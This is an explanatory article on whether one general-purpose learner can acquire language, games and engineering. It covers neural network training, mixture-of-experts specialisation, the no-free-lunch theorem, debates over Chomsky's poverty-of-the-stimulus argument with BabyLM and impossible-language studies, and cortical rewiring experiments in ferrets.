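# Can one general learning system acquire language, games and engineering, and what would that mean for advanced AI?

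## What counts as one learner, and what counts as a module

One person can learn to talk, play chess and design a bridge, while a chess engine, a program that plays better than any human, can do nothing else. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether a single general-purpose learner, a system whose learning method wasn't built for any particular domain, can master domains as different as these, or whether each needs its own machinery. People who disagree about the answer sometimes use the same words for different things. "One learner" can refer to a method, a trained network or a whole working system, and "module", the usual name for a dedicated part, has at least four uses.

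### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers (the pixels of a picture, or codes that stand for words), multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and outputs numbers. The multipliers are the network's weights. They start out random, and whatever the network learns is stored in them.

Engineers train the weights by gradient descent. They first choose a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. Calculus then gives, for each weight *w*, the slope of the loss *L*: how fast the loss would rise if *w* grew a little. The training program moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

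*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. Take a network with one weight, which multiplies its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight is currently 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope is −16. With *η* at 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8, the output to 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76; more steps bring the weight close to 3. Large networks have billions of weights and find all the slopes together by back-propagation, which Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* explains as tracing an output back to the computations that produced it. Nothing in the rule refers to language, chess or bridges.

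Language models begin with pretraining, in which the network is trained to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text that covers almost every subject. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) gives the loss for its own model as −Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎), which is smaller when the network gave more probability to the token that actually came next. A token that was given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that was given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

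Reinforcement learning needs no right answer to copy. The system tries actions and receives a reward when the outcome is good, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing model named Gamer that was trained first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. After further pretraining on about 2,400 hours of recorded play, it reached 34.4% and 47.9% of the milestones in two side quests that its developers had kept out of the training data. After instruction on annotated play and then reinforcement learning, it reached 80.0% and 83.6%. Both later steps contributed to that rise, so it can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, and the quests came from a game the model had already been trained on.

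### One method, one set of weights, one working system

Someone who says that one learner can do many things may mean only that one learning method can, starting with a new network each time. An example is DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). It trains three networks side by side: a world model that predicts the outcome of an action, a critic that estimates how valuable that outcome is, and an actor that picks the action. With the same settings throughout, the algorithm outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, from robot locomotion to Atari games, and it was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. But as Luo and colleagues point out, each task got its own networks, so the weights trained on Minecraft contain nothing learned from Atari.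 Hafner and colleagues left a single world model for many domains to future work. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, also reused one method and trained a separate network for each game.

A stronger claim is that one set of weights can do everything. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt, DeepMind's Gato. Its developers turned text, images, button presses and the joint movements of a robot arm into one stream of tokens, and trained a network of 1.2 billion weights to predict the text and actions in it. The same weights could chat, caption pictures, play Atari and stack blocks. Gato reached more than half of an expert agent's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, but the single-game agents it had learned to imitate still beat it at Atari. Sharing weights also doesn't show whether practice at one task helped with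 another or the network simply had room for all of them. For that reason, Luo and colleagues treat success on an unseen game as a separate test.

The claim may also concern a working system that calls on tools or other models. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of the small binding proteins that were tested in the laboratory, and specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement. Of 322 designs, 35 bound their targets, a result that GPT-6.2 and the specialist models produced together.

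A system can perform a task well even if the model inside it has learned little about that task. A language model that forwards every chess position to a chess engine is, as a system, a superb chess player, though its own weights may contain hardly any chess. The human example is ambiguous in the same way. A bridge designer today works with structural analysis software, but few would say that the designer has learned the software's arithmetic.

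### Four things people call a module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave "module" its strictest meaning in a 1983 book. He listed nine marks of a mental module, among them speed, automatic operation, a fixed place in the brain and an inborn timetable of development, and counted a system as modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the two that matter most here. A module is domain-specific, which means it handles only a narrow class of inputs, such as faces or sentences. It is also informationally encapsulated, which means that while it works it can use only its input and its own private store of information, not anything else the person knows. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has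 measured them with a ruler. Fodor thought that perception and language systems are modular in this sense, but that the reasoning and planning needed to design a bridge are not, because reasoning can draw on anything one believes.

Even language processing may not be fully encapsulated. When a cough replaces the first sound of "eel" in a recorded sentence, listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Many later authors stopped requiring modules to be encapsulated. *Modularity in Cognition*, which defends this looser usage, argues that critics overlook the main reason evolutionary psychologists speak of modules, which is functional specialisation. On this view, a part is a module if it does a particular job.

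That looser sense allows for a specialised region that forms through learning. According to Scientific American, some people who lose their speech after a stroke can still add numbers, compose music and play chess as well as before. Some of the tissue they lost therefore mattered for speech but not for chess. Such damage shows that the adult brain is specialised, but not whether the region was reserved for language at birth or became specialised through years of hearing people talk.

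In engineering, the word attaches most often to the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts network, and here it misleads. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wanted networks with far more weights at little extra computing cost. They built a layer out of many small parallel networks, the experts, plus a gating network, now usually called the router, that scores the experts afresh at each position in the text. Only the few with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

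*y* = Σ *G*(*x*)ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *G*(*x*)ᵢ is its score, which is zero for every expert that isn't chosen. The model that Wang and colleagues trained has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 of them for each token, so each token uses about 1 billion of the model's 14 billion weights.

Nobody assigns the experts to subjects. The router and experts learn together by back-propagation, and the usual training method discourages experts from specialising by subject. Shazeer and colleagues noticed that the router tended to favour the same few experts, which then trained faster and were chosen even more often, so they added a penalty for uneven use. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) observes that if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, this penalty spreads each subject over many experts.

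Lasy and colleagues also tested what the experts respond to. They broke the network's internal activity into narrow features that a person can label, took the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would run, and grouped these by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 in one group. The average was 11.3 groups in one model and 10.8 in another, compared with about 16.6 for features assigned at random, so each expert's features are at most slightly related in meaning. Other work supports this. *The Expert Strikes Back (2026)* describes experts that do things as narrow as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and Wang and colleagues found experts in standard models that handle prepositions or punctuation. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, a standard model's scores on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points.

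Such networks can still have specialised regions. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked individual neurons, the small units inside each expert, by how much they contributed on texts from different domains, such as mathematics, medicine and code. The top neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same domain, and by 15–24% between samples from different domains. These sets of neurons were spread across many experts, but unevenly, with 13–23% of the experts holding most of the neurons that served only one domain. Engineers set the boundaries between experts before training, and the specialisation that training produces matches those boundaries only loosely.

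Changing the training rule can bring the two closer together. Wang and colleagues restricted all tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts, reasoning that a document usually stays on one subject. Groups of experts for mathematics and for code then formed without any subject labels, and keeping just a quarter of the experts lowered performance by only about 1 point.

Finally, "module" can mean an external tool. GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for biology, can use a plug-in to reach more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. Engineers can remove such a tool without changing the model's weights. A tool also fits Fodor's strict definition better than most parts of a network do. For example, a chess engine that receives a position and returns a move is domain-specific and has no access to the rest of the conversation.

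### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

One mathematical argument seems to settle the question in favour of dedicated machinery. It starts from the fact that many rules fit any set of observations but give different predictions for unseen cases. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of these rules over others. The bias can be hard, ruling out some patterns by construction, or soft, favouring some over others. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, have a hard bias because they apply the same small pattern detectors at every spot in the picture. Universal grammar is the hypothesis that humans are born with an inductive bias specific to language, in the form of knowledge or constraints.

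Suppose that a learner has to say, for each of four days, whether the sun rose. It has seen Monday (yes) and Tuesday (yes) and must guess Wednesday and Thursday. Four continuations are possible. One learner expects more of the same, and another expects a change:

| What happens on Wednesday and Thursday | Correct guesses, "yes, yes" learner | Correct guesses, "no, no" learner |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 0 |
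| yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 8 | 4 | 4 |

A learner that guesses "yes, no" also gets 4 out of 8, as does every other learner. In 1996 David Wolpert proved the general result, called the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right. Many authors have concluded that each kind of problem needs a learner made for it.

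The conclusion does not follow, because a team of specialists with a rule for choosing among them is itself a learner, and it also averages 50%. The theorem therefore gives a collection of modules no advantage over a single general method.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, object to the averaging itself, because it gives every possible labelling equal weight and nearly all labellings are noise. They make this exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. For a string of a million random yes-or-no labels, the chance that any program at least 20 bits shorter than the string can reproduce it is below one in 500,000. By contrast, when they used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets, they saved a great deal of space on most of them, which is possible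 only if the labels follow patterns.

If real problems mostly have simple structure, a bias towards simplicity can help with many of them. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which didn't help here because the neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other. The networks still predicted well, and a bias towards simple solutions accounted for nearly all of their success. Language models have the same bias. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences as the rules behind them grew more complex, and even untrained networks with random weights assigned higher probability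 to simple sequences.

This answers the objection to general learners based on the theorem, but it does not show that a general learner is the best choice for every problem. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the network design behind today's language models, fail at some simple problems with recursive structure. The amount of data also matters. In their image tests, a large, flexible network did worse than a small one on small data sets but better on a large one. A blend of the two, with a penalty that favoured the small network, did well on both. The evidence from the tables supports only the claim about one learning method, because each table had its own convolutional network, trained from scratch.

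## Can grammar be learned from text alone?

Language is the best-known example of an ability thought to need its own learning mechanism. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children cannot work out the grammar of their language from what they hear, however good they are at learning in general. He holds that children are born with a universal grammar that rules out most conceivable grammars. Engineers build no such constraints into language models, yet the models write fluent, grammatical text. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what this implies for how children learn grammar.

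### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving a verb to the front, so that "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" A child who hears many such questions could conclude that the verb to move is the first "is" in the sentence, or that it is the "is" of the main clause. Both rules produce the same question from a short sentence, but different questions from "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which English speakers reject, while moving the main-clause "is" gives the correct question, "Is the man who is tall happy?"

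No rule based on counting words would work, because a subject can be any length ("the man who is taller than the man who is short"). Rules of grammar apply to phrases and clauses rather than word positions, a property linguists call structure dependence.

Chomsky concluded that children bring structure dependence with them. The philosopher Gabe Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, breaks arguments of this kind into steps. For question formation they run as follows:

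1. Adult speakers of English follow the main-clause rule.
2. Children mostly hear short questions, which fit both rules. Chomsky thought that someone could live for years without hearing a question that tells the rules apart.
3. Children have general learning abilities, such as noticing patterns and keeping track of order.
4. Those abilities would lead a child from short questions to the first-"is" rule, which is simpler to state. Yet children never make the mistakes it predicts, according to Dupre, so something inborn must steer them away from it.
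5. Nobody can state the main-clause rule without notions such as clause and subject, which have no use outside language. Whatever steers children is therefore specific to language.

Critics have attacked each of these steps. The last one matters most for whether language needs its own mental machinery, because Chomsky's opponents don't think a newborn's mind is blank either. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, for example, credits children with inborn abilities to find patterns, share attention and guess what other people intend. He denies only that any of these abilities is specific to language.

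Another version of the argument concerns sentences that nobody says. English speakers can't turn "Maria ate fish and rice" into the question "What did Maria eat fish and?" Children never hear that question, but they also never hear countless grammatical sentences, so its absence is poor evidence that it breaks a rule, yet adults know that it does. Dupre notes that critics of inborn grammar have to explain every such piece of knowledge by general learning, while defenders need only one that general learning can't explain.

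### What a language model can prove

In a chapter called *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argues that language models are the best theory of human language so far, if the best theory is the one that predicts best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, his argument starts from how rarely the models make grammatical errors. The models start without inborn grammar and don't sharply divide syntax, the arrangement of words into sentences, from meaning. He therefore thinks linguists should stop assuming that human language involves either an inborn grammar or such a division.

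Fluent text doesn't prove that a model has learned grammar, since the model could be combining familiar phrases. The raw probabilities a model assigns to sentences don't prove it either. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

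Researchers test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that relied on neighbouring words would choose "is". In one such test, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability for every plural subject and for 79% of the singular ones. People get 85% of such verbs right.

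A more telling experiment removes the evidence that a learner supposedly needs. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which every verb stood right beside its subject, so nothing in the text showed whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the noun just before it. The networks still favoured "The key to the cabinets is" over "are", as people do. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), a reply to critics, describes a similar result for question formation. Early networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. When Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on the same sentences with a more realistic objective, the networks learned the rule based on sentence structure.

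These results count against the fourth step of Chomsky's argument because they show that a general learner can reach a structural rule from ambiguous evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them possibility proofs. A model can show that grammar is learnable from data, but not that children learn it that way. The proof applies to children only if the model has no advantage over them that makes up for the missing evidence.

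Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn to talk, thinks the difference is unimportant. In a commentary printed with Futrell and Mahowald's article, he grants that the models need implausible amounts of text, but says they prove that a learner can acquire grammar without built-in rules and categories. He thinks the only remaining question is how learners do it. The models do refute the claim that no learner could acquire grammar this way. But Chomsky's argument is about learning from the little that a child hears, so the amount of text matters.

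### The data gap in numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. In another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson cite a figure of 7 to 10 million from the same study. At these rates, a child has heard 10 to 50 million words by age five and 20 to 100 million by age ten. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses about 50 million for age five. Several studies suggest that children handle syntax much as adults do by that age.

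Companies train current language models on tens of trillions of tokens. Even 10 trillion is 200,000 times the number of words that five-year-old has heard, at 10 million words a year. Tokens are often shorter than words, but that narrows the gap only slightly.

Universal grammar is one possible explanation for the gap between children and neural networks. Researchers have tested a version of this idea by building phrase structure into the networks. According to Futrell and Mahowald, such networks learn somewhat more from the same amount of text but remain far behind children. The gap could also be due to a better general learning method in children, or to something that text leaves out.

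Unlike a system trained only on text, children can see what people are talking about. Vong and colleagues trained a network on video and sound from a camera that one child wore over about a year and a half. The network then matched words such as "ball" to new pictures about as well as CLIP, an image-labelling model trained on far more data. The experiment tested word meanings, and it is still unclear how much such recordings would help with grammar. Extra information can even make learning harder, because the learner has more possible connections to sort through.

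### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tackles the data gap directly. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The usual grammar test is BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability. Bazin and colleagues compared scores from several rounds of the challenge and from related studies:

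| Model | Words of training text | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | BLiMP | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | BLiMP | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | BLiMP | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | PoSH-Bench | 65% |
| Individual people | | BLiMP | about 90% |
| Guessing | | either | 50% |

GPT-BERT won the 2024 round. It is trained partly to predict the next word, as GPT-2 is, and partly to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of them. Models trained to fill in hidden words do better on these tests than models trained only to predict the next word, but their training is less like a child's experience, because a child hears the words of a sentence in order.

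*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 32 models. The organisers limited repetition for the first time, allowing at most the equivalent of ten passes through the permitted text, because hearing the same sentence dozens of times is unlike a child's experience. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained for comparison. The winning entry averaged 58.4 on a set of language tasks covering grammar, reading comprehension and world knowledge, while the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored 58.3 and GPT-BERT scored 57.3.

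On grammar alone, some models came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had trained on far more text. This is the best evidence so far that models can learn a large part of English grammar without trillions of words. Bazin and colleagues also find that most of the learning happens within the first 10 million words.

A model can do well on the tasks without closely resembling people. Charpentier and colleagues also scored the models on how closely they matched people's reading times, the ages at which children learn particular words, and the endings people give to invented words. The 10-million-word model with the best task average scored only 8.4 on this measure, while a mixture-of-experts model with a lower task average, 53.2, scored 31.5.

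The models do worst on the constructions at the centre of Chomsky's argument. PoSH-Bench, a 2026 test, has 4,500 minimal pairs that cover question formation and other examples often cited by nativists, who believe grammar is inborn. GPT-2 models trained on 10 million words got 65% right overall, but were barely better than chance on question formation. Training on 50 million words didn't help, and neither did switching between child-oriented text and Wikipedia.

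Lan, Chemla and Katzir found the same weakness with questions that have two gaps. English allows "Which article did you file without reading?", where "article" is the object of both verbs, but not "Which article did you file the report without reading?" Networks trained on about 10 million words of recorded conversations with children could hardly tell the allowed questions from the disallowed ones.

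Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor show that universal grammar is necessary. The second conclusion is fair, since today's small models may have failed only because their designers haven't found the right method. The networks that failed at questions also used the GPT-2 design, which scores lower than GPT-BERT on BLiMP, so the design may partly explain their failure.

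Bazin and colleagues' second argument is weaker. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from talk with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models and children learn in different ways, because a good model of a child should benefit from the kind of input children get. But researchers disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them. Tsimane children in Bolivia, for example, learn to talk despite hearing very little of it.

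Almost all these scores are for English. Ármannsson and colleagues tested leading models from 2024 on a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model got 57% right and almost all the others fell below chance, although they had probably been trained on far more Icelandic than a child hears. Children seem to master the pattern by the time they have heard 20 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth BabyLM round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

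### Impossible languages

Universal grammar is also meant to explain why human languages vary less than they might. No known language forms sentences by reversing the word order of another or by counting words. Generative linguists, who work in the tradition Chomsky founded, call languages with such rules impossible and hold that children couldn't acquire them naturally. Moro, Greco and Cappa argued in 2023 that language models can learn both possible and impossible languages, and so can't explain why human languages have the form they do.

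Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024, in *Mission: Impossible language models*. They trained separate GPT-2 models from scratch on ordinary English and on several altered versions of the same text. One version reversed the text. Another moved every even-numbered word to the front, which would turn "the dog chased a cat" into "dog a the chased cat". Others shuffled the words by a fixed but extremely complicated rule, or placed a marker exactly four tokens from the verb.

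To see how easily the network learned each version, they followed its perplexity on the text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎) )

The exponent in the perplexity formula is the pretraining loss, averaged over the *N* tokens of the text. If a network gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2; if it gives each 1/100, its perplexity is 100. Perplexity fell fastest on ordinary English. Futrell and Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, take this as proof that the networks don't learn every language equally well.

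Results from English might not hold for other languages, however. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested languages from several families and made a stricter comparison, checking whether the network learned every real language better than every impossible one. It did not, because a scrambled version of one language was sometimes easier for it to learn than the real form of another.

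*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports a still more negative result. The models learned each real language about as easily as its altered variants, and they often did better on the impossible version. The paper concludes that if perplexity is a good measure of how easily a model learns, the models lack the human biases that make the altered languages impossible.

Perplexity depends partly on how a language builds its words and how the software splits them into tokens, so a difference in perplexity between Finnish and English may have little to do with how learnable they are. Comparing a language with a scrambled version of itself avoids much of this problem, but scrambling can also change how predictable the text is. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that the ranking used by Kallini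 and colleagues is arbitrary because nobody has a principled scale of impossibility, and that strong claims on either side are premature.

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his co-author Mitchell argue that infants learn language quickly because they have inborn expectations about it, whereas language models need enormous amounts of text yet learn many impossible languages easily. They say that Kallini and colleagues found only two impossible languages that were harder to learn than English. Bowers and Mitchell argue that a network's success with even some impossible languages is enough to show that it doesn't learn as people do, and that its difficulty with randomly shuffled text proves little.

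Futrell and Mahowald answer that every altered version in the 2024 study was harder to learn than English. They also reject the standard, since it isn't clear that people meet it. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, German speakers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. In a 1993 study using invented rules, a man with an exceptional gift for languages seems to have mastered an impossible word order and an impossible kind of agreement, but not a rule that involved counting words.

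This evidence is weaker than it looks because the learners were adults, who can treat a strange rule as a puzzle and solve it by reasoning. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what an infant would pick up from conversation, and no one can ethically test that by raising a child on an impossible language. Bowers and Mitchell make a good case against treating a language model as a copy of a child, but they don't refute the more modest claim that a model can show which biases help a learner with language.

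The size of the gap seems to depend on both the rule and the network. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 networks on reversed sentences and found a loss up to 2.25 times as high as on normal ones. A second rule placed the negation according to whether a sentence had an odd or even number of words. This rule made almost no difference on the BabyLM text, perhaps because the loss is averaged over all tokens and the rule affects only a few of them. LSTMs, an older kind of network, did about equally well in every condition. Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, so these results are tentative.

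### Soft biases and the reply from generative linguistics

The impossible-language results create a dilemma for defenders of language models. A model that resembles a human learner should learn human languages more easily than impossible ones. But if the difference comes from a bias specific to language, it supports Chomsky's view. The models are evidence against his view only if the difference comes from biases that are useful for many things besides language.

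Futrell and Mahowald argue that grammar can be learned from text alone. Their article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* begins with a belief that linguists and statisticians once shared, that a learner with too many rules to choose from would pick a bad one that happened to fit the data. On this view, a good learner needed a short list of possible rules, which universal grammar would supply.

In the late 2010s researchers found that this isn't generally true of neural networks. As a network grows, its errors on new data first fall and then rise, as the old theory predicts. But once it is large enough to memorise all its training data, making it larger still can reduce the errors again, a pattern called double descent. Large networks can represent absurd rules, but training tends to steer them towards simple ones. Goldblum and colleagues measured this soft inductive bias in other kinds of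 data. Short lists are therefore not logically necessary, though they could still be how children learn.

Futrell and Mahowald describe two soft biases that seem to suit language. One is a bias toward information locality, where words that help predict each other stand close together. For example, English speakers say "big brown box" rather than "brown big box", which puts "brown" next to the word it helps predict, since boxes are often brown. Predicting the next token seems to give a network the same bias, and many of the languages that were hard for Kallini's networks to learn moved related words apart.

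The other is a preference for low sensitivity. A function is sensitive if a small change in the input changes the output drastically. Whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s is the extreme case, because flipping any digit changes the answer. A transformer can represent such a function, but only with very precise weights, and shifting them slightly makes the function less sensitive. Gradient descent is therefore unlikely to learn it. Such functions are also rare in human languages. People struggle with "I am not not not not wearing a tie" because its meaning depends on whether the number of "nots" is odd or even.

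Both preferences extend beyond language, and neither forbids anything outright. Futrell and Mahowald accept that children have inborn biases, some of which may be specific to language, but they reject the claim that the biases *must* be narrowly linguistic and absolute.

Bolhuis and other generative linguists reply that language models are "useless for linguistics", in a commentary that Futrell and Mahowald quote at length. They say the models estimate the probabilities of strings of words, whereas human language rests on a mental system that builds hierarchical structures of thought, and strings are only its output. Other critics compare neural networks to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, which could reproduce any planet's path by adding circles to circles, and so did not explain why the planets moved as they did.

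Futrell and Mahowald respond that training on strings doesn't limit a network to representing strings. Children also receive sound without sentence diagrams, and nobody concludes that they know only sounds. Researchers have found traces of hierarchical structure inside trained networks and have changed a network's output by altering those traces. The comparison with epicycles also fails to the extent that networks learn some languages more easily than others, although the results from 2025 leave that extent uncertain.

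In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dupre gives a more careful version of the generative objection. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about people's knowledge of grammar, but a text also reflects the writer's beliefs, aims and memory limits. A network that compresses this whole mixture efficiently may never isolate the grammar within it. It could then produce the same sentences as a person while relying on different knowledge. Futrell and Mahowald point out that linguists face the same mixture when they study people, because they too must infer a grammar from behaviour alone. The difficulty therefore applies to both people and networks, but that doesn't show that a network's grammar matches a person's.

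Futrell and Mahowald observe that formal linguistics hasn't produced a system that learns a language in practice as well as neural networks do. The argument that children can learn from so few words because they have an inborn grammar would be much stronger if there were a working model that had such a grammar and needed only 50 million words.

### Language as a separate faculty

The models are evidence against an inborn language faculty only if they start without one. Engineers designed the transformer with text in mind, and its attention mechanism can link words that are far apart, as structural rules require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore acknowledges that the design might contain a hidden bias towards hierarchical grammar. A 2020 study by McCoy, Frank and Linzen found no such bias in several kinds of network. Gato, which handled pictures and robot movements as well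 as text, was also a transformer, so any bias in the design doesn't limit it to language.

A learning method that isn't restricted to language can therefore acquire most of English grammar from text, with no built-in rules. But the models that succeed on the hardest constructions were trained on far more words than any child hears, or on artificial datasets. Researchers don't yet know whether a child's 50 million words are enough without some inborn knowledge of language. It would be strong evidence that they are if a general learner went through those words once, in roughly the order a child hears them, and could then form questions as a five-year-old can.

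Even if grammar can be learned from text alone, language could still have a separate place in the mind. The adult brain contains a network of areas that respond selectively to language, and a specialised region can form through learning.

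## Language in the human brain: inborn region or general learning tissue?

The human brain is the obvious model for a general-purpose learner because it can learn language, games and engineering, but it could also be a collection of inborn specialized systems. Adults have brain areas that respond to language and little else. Researchers disagree about whether those areas evolved for language or began as ordinary tissue that learned it. Most of the argument concerns the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles much of perception, speech and planning.

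### Evolved modules or a universal learner

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby described the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". On their view, natural selection built a separate program for each problem that human ancestors kept meeting, such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing a mate or watching for predators. These programs are largely inborn, and they are modules in the looser sense that each has a particular job. According to the encyclopedia article *Innate Ideas, Nativism*, the psychologist Steven Pinker fits language into this scheme as an instinct found only in humans.

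In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell defends nearly the opposite view. He thinks genes supply the machinery for learning and reward, a rough plan of the brain and a small library of simple circuits, and that experience supplies the rest. In his account, the brain still has distinct parts. The cortex resembles a bank of general-purpose chips that can take on many functions, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control which areas exchange signals.

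One of Cannell's arguments is that genes can store too little information to build many detailed skills into a large brain. Genes could specify every connection in a worm's brain of a few hundred neurons, but the human primary visual cortex alone has about 200 million neurons, and genes can only describe an area that large as a simple repeating pattern. Cannell admits that the argument is hard to quantify, because evolution also gains a great deal by giving an animal useful skills at birth.

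### A uniform cortex, and ferrets that saw with the wrong part of it

The idea of a universal learner goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. Almost all of the cortex has about six layers of cells and similar local circuits. In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that all cortical areas perform the same basic operation, and that they differ in function, such as vision or hearing, because they receive different signals.

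The uniformity is only approximate. Parts of the motor cortex, which controls movement, have unusually large output cells, and the fine wiring of the first visual areas differs from that of other regions. Tissue that looks alike under a microscope could also differ in its inborn connection strengths. A better test is to send an area signals it doesn't normally receive and see what develops.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex in ferrets. One day after birth, they cut the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the cortex, and destroyed one of the places where nerve fibres from the eyes usually end. The fibres grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so visual signals reached the auditory cortex along connections that normally carry sound.

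When the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns at different angles. In normal visual cortex, each cell prefers lines at a particular angle, and cells with the same preference form patches. In places, these patches fan out around a point like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex had developed the same arrangement. Its cells were as selective as those in normal visual cortex, but the patches were larger and the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre instead of 4.5. The auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets didn't respond to the patterns. Visual input had therefore produced visual circuits in auditory tissue, though they weren't perfect copies of those in normal visual cortex.

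A follow-up experiment rewired only one side of the brain to test whether those circuits contributed to what the animals saw. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the ferrets learned to go one way when a light reached the normal side and the other way when they heard a sound. When a light reached only the rewired side, they went the way they had learned for lights. They could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones through the rewired pathway, but their vision through it was less sharp than normal.

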